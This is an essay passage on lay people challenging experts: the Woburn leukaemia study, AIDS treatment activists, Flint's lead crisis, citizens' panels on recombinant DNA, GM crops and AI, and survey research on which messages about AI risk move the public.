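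FACE members described the problem at a seminar at Harvard's School of Public Health. Two statisticians there, Marvin Zelen and Stephen Lagakos, offered to do a study if FACE supplied volunteers to interview residents by telephone. The school announced the survey in November 1981 (Sherwood, 1981, *SPH to Study Woburn Toxic Problem*). The statisticians estimated that the survey would have cost between $500,000 and $750,000 without volunteers, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Tainted Water Linked to Cancer*.

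Between April and September 1982, 235 volunteers, about half of them from Woburn, asked families about pregnancies since 1960, children's illnesses and where they had lived. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-Up Study* (1997) puts the number of households surveyed at 3,257, while the Crimson put it at 7,000 in 1984. The researchers combined the answers with a state model of water flow through the city's pipes to estimate what share of each household's water came from wells G and H each year. A child's total exposure was the sum of those yearly shares, so a child whose home got all its water from those wells for two years would score 2.

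In February 1984 Lagakos and Zelen presented the results to more than 200 townspeople. Children with leukaemia had received 21% of their water from the two wells, compared with 10% for other children. *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn* (Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen, 1986) also found associations between the wells and some birth defects, kidney and lung disorders, and deaths around birth since 1970, but not miscarriage.

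### Was the Woburn survey biased?

The journal printed the article with comments by other specialists. The harshest was *Comment* (1986), by the epidemiologist Brian MacMahon, a colleague at Harvard. He pointed out that six of the interviewers came from families of children with leukaemia, and that some of them were suing over the water. FACE members had also helped to train the other interviewers. The people the interviewers telephoned knew which side of the city they lived on, and those who feared the water might remember more illnesses, or report minor ones that other parents would forget.

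The researchers had anticipated much of this. They tried to keep interviewers from knowing whether a household was in the exposed area. They repeated the analysis without the six interviewers and got almost the same results, though MacMahon replied that leaving out six people in 235 could hardly have changed the results. They looked for medical records for 96 of the reported disorders and found records for 66, which confirmed 62 of them, with no important difference between exposed and unexposed areas. In years when the wells were not pumping, problems in pregnancy were about equally common in the east and west of the city.

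The epidemiologists Shanna Swan and James Robins were sympathetic to the study but not fully reassured. They argued that residents may have worried less about pregnancies after the wells closed, and that the parents of children born in the early 1960s may have worried less because those children had grown up. They cited a survey near a Californian waste site, where two-thirds of the miscarriages and low birth weights reported in the exposed area turned out to be errors, compared with none in the comparison area. They found no evidence of such a bias in Woburn, but the study's researchers had not checked any families who reported no problems.

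The leukaemia result was less vulnerable to this criticism because hospitals and registries had identified the cases, and people rarely misremember where they lived. A different weakness was that everyone already knew the cases were concentrated in East Woburn, so almost anything particular to East Woburn would appear to be associated with them. Walter Rogan, a government epidemiologist, noted that this would include using the local bank or post office. He compared it to firing at a wall and then painting the target around the holes.

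MacMahon also argued that if the water caused leukaemia, the study's more precise measure of exposure should have shown a stronger relationship than its simpler one, but it showed a weaker one. Children with any exposure had about three times the leukaemia rate of those with none. When the researchers modelled the amount of exposure instead, each extra unit multiplied the rate by e^0.33, or about 1.4. The average exposed child had a score of 2.12, which gives e^(2.12 × 0.33), or about twice the rate. After 1979 new cases appeared in West Woburn, which had never received water from the wells.

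There were also very few cases. Ross Prentice, a biostatistician, calculated that if the water had no effect, a link between leukaemia and total exposure at least this strong would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Removing a single child from the data raised that figure to 42%. He considered the evidence on leukaemia "suggestive, but not strong".

### What the state found later

The health department eventually did its own study of 21 children diagnosed between 1969 and 1989, matching each with two other Woburn children of the same age and sex. A professional did the interviews, and a better model of the pipes estimated exposure month by month in more than 50 zones, compared with the Harvard team's five.

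The study found that the odds of leukaemia were 8.3 times as high for children whose mothers had probably drunk well water while pregnant, and that the odds rose with the amount of well water that reached the home. The water the children drank themselves seemed to make almost no difference (an odds ratio of 1.2). But the 95% confidence interval for the pregnancy figure ran from 0.73 to 95, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight protective effect to a very large increase in risk. Costas, Knorr and Condon later published the finding in a scientific journal as *A case control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (2002).

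The state's evidence gave less support to the reports of birth defects that the volunteers had heard. A separate study, finished in 1994, found that Woburn's rates of birth defects were generally no different from those of 12 surrounding communities. The residents were right that there was a leukaemia cluster and probably right that the water contributed to it, though after 15 years of research nobody could say by how much. No Woburn child developed leukaemia between mid-1986 and early 1994. That would fit with the wells being responsible, but the disease is so rare that the gap could also be due to chance.

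Without waiting for the science, several families sued companies with factories near the wells in May 1982, and they later used the Harvard study as evidence, according to The Harvard Crimson's *SPH Study To Be Used As Evidence In Woburn*. The jury cleared Beatrice Foods but allowed the case against W. R. Grace to continue, and Grace settled for $8 million, according to Northern Kentucky University's *Spatial Analysis in Public Health*. FACE members also testified to Congress in favour of the Superfund law, which pays to clean up toxic sites. Latowsky, who directed FACE for eight years, credits it with persuading Massachusetts to set up a cancer registry. The registry soon helped the state find new cases in Woburn, so officials no longer had to rely on parents to count them.

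### Popular epidemiology

The sociologist Phil Brown called the residents' work "popular epidemiology". *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* (Brown, 1992) defines this as the process by which lay people gather data and "direct and marshal the knowledge and resources of experts" to understand and treat a disease and prevent further cases. The definition includes getting rid of the pollution responsible, so it covers campaigning as well as research. The residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, had done something similar a few years earlier.

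Brown found that residents and professionals disagreed about how good data must be and how strong a statistical result must be before anyone acts. Much of the argument over Woburn was about these standards. Epidemiologists try to avoid announcing a cause that later proves false, but parents who are still giving their children the water have more to lose if the experts miss a real cause.

Swan and Robins explained why any such study would struggle to meet the usual standards. Chemicals in drinking water would probably raise the rate of a disease by 30–50% at most, and critics can nearly always suggest another explanation for an increase that small. If a study finds a much larger increase, other scientists find the result implausible, because factory workers absorb up to a thousand times as much solvent without obvious epidemics of leukaemia. Swan and Robins therefore thought that officials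 should treat an association like Woburn's as real until better evidence showed that the risk was trivial. They also thought it unfair to criticise the study for using volunteers when neither government nor industry had been willing to pay for professionals.

A community that follows that advice may blame the wrong source. If something else in Woburn was causing leukaemia, closing two wells and suing the factories around them would not have removed it. MacMahon thought this was a real possibility, since even on the researchers' own figures the wells explained only about half of the extra cases. The advice is easier to accept as a reason to close a well, which a city can replace, than as a reason to award damages.

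### AIDS: patients who learned trial design

By the mid-1980s thousands of Americans had died of AIDS, and patients wanted drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved. They formed "buyers' clubs" to import and share them. In 1986 John James, a former computer programmer who published the newsletter AIDS Treatment News, warned that relying only on official information was "a form of group suicide". Activists later realised that faster approval would achieve little if there were few drugs to approve, so they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the government's clinical trials.

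ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, became known for its protests. It took part in demonstrations at the FDA in 1988 and the NIH in 1990 that each drew more than 1,000 people. Some of its members also set out to learn the science. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995), a sociologist's account based partly on interviews with activists and researchers, describes how they did it.

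Mark Harrington had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts when he joined ACT UP in New York. He stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. In San Francisco, Brenda Lein went to her first meeting of a treatment committee and left with about a foot of papers on a single drug. She understood nothing at first, but after reading them about ten times, she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own slang, like surfing. Activists often began with the plan for one trial and worked back to the biology of the virus.

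Douglas Richman, a virologist, said he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first lecture to the researchers, but he later considered Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor. Harrington had acquired what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. Unlike the Cumbrian sheep farmers, activists like him could argue in the researchers' technical language, and Epstein found that researchers then felt obliged to answer them.

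### What the activists wanted to change

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients by chance to one treatment or another, so that any later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. Many AIDS researchers also wanted their patients to be as alike as possible and to take no other drugs. Terry Sutton, an activist who was losing his sight to an infection, could not join a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight because he had already taken another drug for the infection. His roommate was putting off all treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later.

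Activists argued that rules like these were cruel and also made the science worse. Desperate patients lied about their medical history to get into trials, or secretly took other drugs once they were in, so researchers ended up with data that looked reliable but wasn't. Researchers also learned little about how a drug would work in most real patients when the trial excluded them.

Scientists were already debating this. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use uniform patients to get a clear answer, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the mess of ordinary medical practice. James read about the distinction in a book and explained it in his newsletter. After that, activists who asked for looser rules could say they were taking one side of a dispute between scientists, and they found statisticians who agreed with them.

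Activists also combined arguments about fairness and evidence when they challenged who could take part in trials. Most of the early participants were middle-class white men. Activists said it was unfair to deny experimental drugs to women, ethnic minorities and people who injected drugs. They added that doctors would need to know whether the drugs worked in all of these groups. This gave researchers a scientific reason to include them, even if the fairness argument was unpersuasive.

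Trials began to admit a wider range of patients and to let them take other medicines. Regulators created new ways for patients to get drugs that were still being tested. Activists won full votes on the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drugs and seats at the FDA meetings on drug approval. They also helped widen the official definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women.

Activists' knowledge was only part of the reason researchers listened to them. Researchers needed patients to enrol and follow instructions, and activists could claim to know what patients would accept. Activists could also bring a thousand angry people to a protest. Epstein thinks this pressure was sometimes necessary, but that it does not explain why researchers changed the design of their trials as well as inviting activists to meetings.

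Whether patients should have been free to take more risks is a harder question. Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, a review of Epstein's later book, describes how the San Francisco activist Martin Delaney had once joined a drug trial for a disease other than AIDS. The drug cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet, and the researchers stopped the trial because of such side effects. Delaney thought the cure was worth the damage and wanted people with AIDS to be able to make the same choice. But patients can only make that choice well if somebody has found out what the drug does, which is harder when everyone can get it without joining a trial.

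### How the experts grew apart from other activists

Some leading activists, particularly in New York, came to share that view. As hopes of a quick cure faded and the benefits of the existing drugs came into doubt, they began to favour the stricter trials they had once attacked, because they wanted at least some solid data. Other activists accused them of conservatism and of being seduced by science.

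AIDS activists had set out to break down the division between experts and lay people, but a similar division formed among the activists themselves. Epstein, borrowing from another study of ACT UP, calls the two groups "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. The lay experts sat on committees with researchers and came to see trials more as researchers did. They were mostly white, well-educated men, and other activists resented their access to officials. These tensions contributed to formal splits in activist groups in several cities.

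It was also unclear whom the treatment activists represented. One former activist, who was finishing medical school when Epstein wrote, said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." A gay researcher asked why the activists should represent gay men any more than he did.

Epstein found little or no evidence that officials had co-opted the activists on the committees in any fundamental sense. The activists may have changed their minds because they had learned more. But an ordinary member would have needed to do much of the same study to tell whether a leader had been persuaded by the evidence or had grown too comfortable with the researchers.

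### Flint: lead in the water

In April 2014, Flint, a poor and mostly Black city under a state-appointed manager, switched from buying Detroit's water to using the Flint River to save money. The treatment plant did not add a chemical that stops water from corroding pipes, so lead from old pipes got into the supply. Lead can damage children's brains, and scientists know of no safe level.

LeeAnne Walters, a mother of four, saw her children develop rashes. Early in 2015 the city measured lead in her tap water at 104 parts per billion and then 397, when the federal government requires action at 15. Walters read the city's documents, saw no mention of corrosion control, and told Miguel Del Toral, a water specialist at the Environmental Protection Agency. He put her in touch with Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech who had exposed lead in the water of Washington, DC, a decade earlier. Edwards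 tested about 30 samples from her house, which averaged more than 2,000 parts per billion. The worst exceeded 13,000.

State officials maintained that Walters's house was an exception. In August 2015 Edwards's team sent 300 sampling kits to Flint. Walters and other residents distributed them, showed people how to use them and collected about 270. One in ten of the sampled homes had more than about 27 parts per billion of lead in its water. The city's official figure for the same measure was 11, but officials had reached it by leaving out two high samples, one from Walters's house. Including them would have put the city over the limit.

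The residents were volunteers rather than a random sample. This does little to make the official result more credible, because federal rules required the city to test the homes most likely to have lead pipes. It should have found more lead than a survey of volunteers did.

Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at a Flint hospital, heard about the missing corrosion control from a friend who had worked at the Environmental Protection Agency. She used her hospital's existing records to compare children's blood tests from before and after the city changed its water source. The share of Flint children under five with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood had risen from 2.4% to 4.9%. In the neighbourhoods with the most lead in the water, it had risen from 4.0% to 10.6%. Outside the city there was no significant change.

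Hanna-Attisha announced her first results on 24 September 2015. State spokespeople disputed them, but within about a week the state's analysts had rechecked their own records and found the same pattern. Flint switched back to Detroit's water on 16 October. Edwards had shown that there was lead in the water and Hanna-Attisha had shown that lead levels in children had risen, and the two findings were much harder to dismiss together.

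Later research made the harm look smaller but did not overturn the finding. A 2018 study of 11 years of blood tests from Flint children found that average lead levels rose by only about 0.1 micrograms per decilitre after the switch and stayed well below 2006 levels. Two of its authors objected to the word "poisoned" because it might lead children to believe they were permanently damaged. Hanna-Attisha's supporters could answer that lead leaves the blood within weeks, so a test may miss it, and that doctors seldom test babies young enough to live on formula made with tap water.

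### Edwards and the activists fall out

Edwards became a hero in Flint, but the alliance later broke down in a disagreement about when the danger had passed. In January 2016 he joined a state committee on the crisis, and his team kept testing the water with government money. That year he attacked an environmental group that was telling residents their bath and shower water contained dangerous chemicals. He thought the group's methods were worthless and feared that people who stopped washing would catch infections. By 2017 he was reporting that lead had fallen to levels normal for an American city with old pipes.

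Many residents did not believe it. Officials had told them for 18 months that the water was safe, and now the man who had proved the officials wrong sat on the officials' committee and was saying something similar. In May 2018, more than 60 residents and activists signed an open letter complaining about how he treated people in Flint and researchers who disagreed with him.

That July, Edwards sued three of his critics for defamation and asked for $3 million. They were Melissa Mays, a prominent Flint activist; Yanna Lambrinidou, who had worked with him on lead in Washington; and Paul Schwartz, a water campaigner. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2019, largely because the statements were opinions protected by the US Constitution. Walters did not join the critics and continued to work with Edwards.

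Edwards had a good scientific case. The same kind of sampling that had revealed the lead now showed that levels were falling, and a community needs experts who don't only confirm its fears. But a family with a lead pipe could not tell from an average whether its own tap was safe. Residents also had no say in who would decide that the crisis was over. Suing was a poor response, because people are less likely to tell an expert they think he is wrong if they expect him to sue them for it.

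### Harm that people could measure

In all three cases, the harm had happened before lay people looked for evidence of it. Parents in Woburn could count sick children, AIDS patients knew who had died, and Walters could collect a sample of her tap water.

Measurements also let each side check the other's claims. Michigan's officials conceded within days because they could compare Hanna-Attisha's numbers with their own, and residents who doubted Edwards's later results could ask another laboratory to test their water. No forecaster has measured superintelligence, so someone who doubts a forecast about it can only ask another forecaster.

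## Can lay panels informed by experts judge an uncertain technology?

Lay people can question experts even when the experts disagree about a danger that nobody can measure yet. A citizens' panel is a group of lay people who hear evidence from experts, deliberate and publish a judgement. Most members start with no connection to the dispute, unlike the residents of Woburn and Flint, who had a stake in the answer.

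### How a panel works

The name depends mostly on size. According to the Institute for Government, a British research organisation, a citizens' assembly has about 50 to 150 members. Organisers tend to call smaller versions juries or panels.

Most organisers now choose panel members by lottery. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures for an assembly that EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 of those 177, weighting the draw so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

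Only about one in 40 of the people invited volunteered. About 49% of the volunteers had a degree, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the questionnaire, and a smaller share of them were on the political right. The weighting brought the share of graduates down to 37.5%. But the organisers did not weight for attitudes to AI, and they suspected that the technical subject had put some people off replying.

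The organisers, or an advisory group they appoint, also choose the expert witnesses. A balanced list includes people who disagree about the main question, which is harder to arrange than one with people from different professions. The British government's *People's Panel on Digital ID* has an oversight group to advise on its design, with members from both Houses of Parliament and specialists in technology and civil liberties.

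Members question the experts and then talk in small groups, where a facilitator tries to stop a few people from dominating. The Swiss members sorted their concerns into eight topics, cut these to five, and drafted proposals on each. On the last day they edited the wording together on a large screen and settled disagreements by vote.

The report then goes to whoever commissioned the panel. A government can promise in advance to answer each recommendation by a set date. If a university or a campaign organises the panel, nobody in government has to answer.

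### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In recombinant DNA research, scientists join genes from different organisms, often by inserting them into bacteria that copy them. In the early 1970s some biologists feared that such bacteria might escape and spread disease. Leading researchers paused part of the work in 1974 until they could agree on precautions. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) released guidelines that sorted laboratories into four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4 (the most secure).

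Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and scientists there disagreed about whether it was safe. After a local newspaper reported the dispute, the city council held two public hearings, the first on the day the guidelines came out. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted a ban. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also decided to set up a review board.

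The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents "from different walks of life" for the panel, and a letter to the council records why he rejected two other designs (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought that if he appointed supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, the partisans would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also thought he would struggle to find biologists who had not already made up their minds.

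He did not choose the members by lottery. They included a nun from a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse, a structural engineer and two former city councillors. Another member, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, had some relevant knowledge, but nobody on the board had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day.

Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health there. Members could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and demand reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

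In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with more safeguards than the NIH required. The most important was that every P3 experiment use bacteria weakened to a federal standard called EK2, which made them very unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Researchers would also have to test whether the new organisms resisted common antibiotics, and check laboratory workers' guts for escaped bacteria.

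The members could not settle how dangerous the research was, but for most of these safeguards they only had to understand what an accident would look like and insist that somebody check for one.

On 7 February 1977 the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. It turned the board's safeguards into law and banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2 bacteria. It also created a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review proposals and visit laboratories. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

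People on the losing side accepted the result. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that Vellucci voted for the ordinance. George Wald, a Nobel-winning Harvard biologist who had opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Neighbouring towns later copied the ordinance, and Somerville's officials proposed a stricter version that would have banned P3 work too.

The epidemics that critics feared did not happen, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. This outcome fits the board's verdict, but it would also fit a decision to add no safeguards, so it does not prove that the board judged the risk well. According to Cambridge Day, the research's supporters had the more polished argument, and the existing data favoured them. It is hard to tell now whether the polish or the data persuaded the board.

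### "GM Nation?"

In 2003 Britain consulted far more people about genetically modified (GM) crops and got an answer that was harder to use. The government had promised to consider lay views alongside expert advice before deciding whether to allow commercial growing, according to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006). The public debate consisted of about 600 meetings in June and July, and around 37,000 people returned feedback forms. More than half of the participants said GM crops should not be introduced under any circumstances, according to the BBC report in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*.

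Anyone could attend the meetings, and people who strongly opposed GM crops had more reason to go than people who didn't mind them. The organisers had expected this problem, so they recruited another 77 people with no previous involvement and put them in ten groups. Each group met twice, with two weeks in between to research the subject. These people started out less decided than those at the open meetings. As they learned more, many became more worried about the risks, but also more willing to accept that the crops might have some benefits.

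The official evaluators, from two universities and the Institute of Food Research, had behind-the-scenes access and collected data for 12 months. They concluded that the debate was an important experiment but had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). They could compare the debate with Ipsos' *GM Food*, a survey of 1,363 people chosen to represent the British population. The wider public was still wary, and 79% of those surveyed agreed that organisations separate from government should regulate GM food.

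In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle and rejected GM beet and oilseed rape. Its large field trials had found that the beet and rape were worse for wildlife than ordinary varieties and that the maize was better. Ministers could therefore have made all three decisions from the trial results alone. Public hostility may still have made them attach stricter conditions to the maize, and those conditions were part of the reason its manufacturer soon gave up on selling it in Britain.

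Most participants in "GM Nation?" attended one meeting and filled in a form, so it is weak evidence about what people conclude after weeks of questioning experts. It is better evidence about open meetings. A campaign that fills a hall can honestly report what the people there thought, but it can't claim that the public agrees with them.

### Panels on AI

An early British panel on AI met around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, recruited members for 12 places with the help of the Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries to select people for such panels. The members drew their evidence largely from the AI Fringe, a programme of public events alongside the summit. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Progress Update* (2023) describes an independent evaluator and an advisory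 group that helped choose the sessions and experts. The panel asked for citizens to have a continuing role in governing AI, but no government had commissioned the panel.

The Swiss assembly was larger and had more time. Its 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit AI, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In a preamble, the members summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. The organisers offered the proposals as a basis for further debate, and no Swiss authority had to reply.

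British campaigners have since run their own assemblies. The House of the People, a project of the grassroots movement Assemble, calls itself a citizens' assembly and has held a sitting on AI. Assemble has also organised local meetings on AI and data centres. According to its *Belfast Assembly on AI and Data Centres*, the Belfast meeting was meant to contribute to a charter of demands to politicians and was open to everybody. It therefore had the same self-selection problem as "GM Nation?".

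Pull the Plug, a lay advocacy group concerned about AI's effects on jobs, communities and the environment, wants the government to go much further and "fund binding Citizens' Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions" (Pull The Plug, *About Us*). If the government refuses, the group says it will set up an assembly itself. On 5 December 2026 it marched through London with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the turnout in the hundreds. Pull the Plug scheduled an open meeting afterwards about the results of what it called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI, apparently the House of the People's.

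The demand has more support among specialists than among the public. An earlier petition for a binding assembly, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, closed in September 2025 with 85 of the 10,000 signatures it needed to get a government reply. In June 2026 a University of Edinburgh report recommended a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, though not a binding one. Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI recommended an assembly in its first and second interim reports, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

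### Does whoever picks the experts decide the result?

Critics of panels say organisers can get the verdict they want by choosing what the members hear. The Swiss assembly provides some evidence for this. The main expert was Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL centre that organised the event. The members later proposed lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. On average, they also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start.

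The choice of topics may have mattered as much as the choice of speakers. In the questionnaire, 63% of people said they were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet the members proposed almost nothing about this risk, apart from the preamble's line about autonomous decisions. They may have found jobs and copyright more pressing, or thought that Switzerland could do little about the most powerful systems. But the organisers' descriptions of the expert sessions do not mention loss of control, and the members would have found it hard to draft a policy on a subject that no expert had explained to them.

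The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This is good evidence that they did not feel manipulated, but weaker evidence that the sessions were balanced, because newcomers to a subject can't easily tell which arguments are missing. The levy on AI providers is better evidence of independence, since an AI research centre had no obvious reason to want it.

The House of the People is more open to this criticism. At its first sitting, in July 2025, the experts included the economist Richard Murphy, who campaigns on tax, and Greenpeace's head of policy. Half of the members came from local assemblies run by the movement, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025). The lottery for places was open only to people who applied. More than 85% of members then backed a list of priorities that began with taxing wealth, according to House of the People's *The People's Charter*. Many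 other Britons may agree with them, but a minister who disliked the charter could easily cite how the members and experts were chosen as a reason to ignore it.

Defenders of panels reply that somebody always picks the experts. A politician who accepts a private briefing from ControlAI or from Google hears one side, and the public may never learn what was said. A panel can publish its list of witnesses so critics can see who is missing. It can also let each side nominate witnesses and let members call their own, as the Cambridge board could.

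The best evidence for the defenders is that Wald and Vellucci accepted a verdict they had argued against. A panel on loss of control over AI could try to earn the same acceptance from the losing side by asking researchers like Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, before it meets, whether each considers the evidence fair. The more fluent speaker could still win, but several weeks of questioning would give the other side more chances to expose a weak argument than a single lecture does.

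### Do governments ignore the reports?

Governments can easily ignore a panel they did not ask for, and a formal duty to respond offers limited protection. The British government had until 14 November 2026 to answer a report on AI by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. It had not done so by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Ministers could take even longer to answer a panel of 40 people chosen by lottery.

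Some citizens' assemblies have been followed by changes in the law. In 2017 an Irish assembly recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry invited randomly chosen people to deliberate online about fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. About 450 people took part, and they wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements. The legislature passed a law with similar requirements that year. The ministry already wanted to act, so the assembly probably affected the content of the law more than whether it passed.

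In all these cases, the authority that would make the decision had asked for the panel's advice or at least agreed to receive it. Cambridge's council also had a moratorium in force, so it could not ignore the report without leaving Harvard and MIT waiting for a decision. The government also sponsored "GM Nation?", but ministers were also waiting for the field trials and could rely on those instead.

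Pull the Plug wants an assembly's verdict to be binding so that ministers could not ignore it. But voters could not remove the members if they chose badly, and an assembly that misunderstood a technical point could turn the mistake into policy. Pull the Plug argues that people "know best what role we want AI to play in our lives". That is a good reason to let them decide what they value, but not to let them judge how likely a given system is to fail. A government could instead promise a parliamentary vote on each recommendation, which would keep elected politicians responsible for the result.

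A campaign that asks for a binding assembly also has to accept that the assembly may decide against it. The assembly's members might hear the evidence and approve the data centres that Pull the Plug's supporters have been marching against, much as the Cambridge board approved the research that Vellucci wanted to ban.

Others want panels to advise international negotiators. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign by Connected by Data and its partners, wants the United Nations' new talks on AI to include "docking points" for hearing and considering evidence from public deliberations around the world, according to the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*.

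In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each is tempted to leave and chase a hare only because he fears the others will. On this view, companies and governments would prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but each needs to trust that its rivals will also slow down. Independent evaluators could check whether they do, and the assembly would be a witness that all sides might believe.

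This depends on whether the stag hunt is the right comparison. A government that thinks it can win the race and control the result would prefer to keep racing even if every other government stopped, so an assembly could not persuade it to stop by reassuring it about the others. Washington and Beijing would also be free to ignore the assembly, whereas Cambridge could close a laboratory that broke its rules.

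## Which messages and messengers move people on AI?

Members of a citizens' panel can question experts for days, but most people get a headline or a minute of video. Campaigners therefore have to choose a frame, which is the aspect of AI they put first, such as jobs, children or extinction. They also have to choose a messenger, the person or organisation the audience hears from.

### Worried about AI, but more worried about other things

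Most Americans already think AI is risky for society. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. Asked how risky AI would be for society, 49% chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale and another 37% chose "somewhat risky". Only 24% chose one of the top two answers for the risk to themselves. Republicans, Democrats and independents gave nearly identical answers about society, so campaigners did not yet need a different warning for each party.

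Warnings about loss of control face a more specific obstacle. In the same survey, 42% agreed and 33% disagreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". People who believe this may well worry about the systems' owners, but they have little reason to fear that nobody could switch a system off.

Polls on regulation look very encouraging for campaigners. *UK Compass*, a 2026 study based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, found that the British public overwhelmingly wanted more active regulation of AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely American voters backed human oversight of AI systems. But the institute itself campaigns on AI, and it asked voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements, so the result depends on how fairly it worded the less popular statement in each pair.

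People can also agree with a pollster without caring enough to act. AI has had low salience, meaning that people consider it less important than other issues. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, though 60% were concerned that AI would disrupt relationships and 57% were concerned about jobs.

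Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the foundation, concluded with their colleagues that most people do not think of AI as an issue in its own right and worry about it mainly as part of problems they already have. If so, a campaign could raise AI's salience by starting from one of those problems. The team then tested which problem to start from.

### Ranking 18 messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most motivate them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control).

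The team used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff, because many people give nearly everything a high mark when they rate messages one at a time. Each person saw 15 screens, each showing four of the 18 messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18). Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

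If a screen shows A, B, C and D, and someone picks A as the best and D as the worst, the researchers learn from those two clicks which option that person prefers in five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. A message that someone sees three times and picks as best twice, and never as worst, scores 2/3. Every screen produces exactly one "best" and one "worst", so the pluses and minuses across all 18 messages cancel out. Some messages will therefore score below zero even if all 18 would move people to act. The scores rank messages against each other and cannot show whether any of them has an effect. Analysts often fit a statistical model instead of counting, but those scores are also relative.

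Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, with existential risk last. The three messages about children performed most consistently, so it mattered little which one people saw. For both jobs and children, describing a risk worked better than appealing to consensus, which is a problem for campaigns that start with a list of worried experts.

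Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it did worst "across all demographics" is slightly too strong. Older people, especially those over 65 with adult children, responded most to messages about jobs and children.

Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower a theme's average substantially. Mental health did poorly largely because of one message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero. Extinction might also have done better with stronger messages, although the researchers found that the theme generally mattered more than how they presented it.

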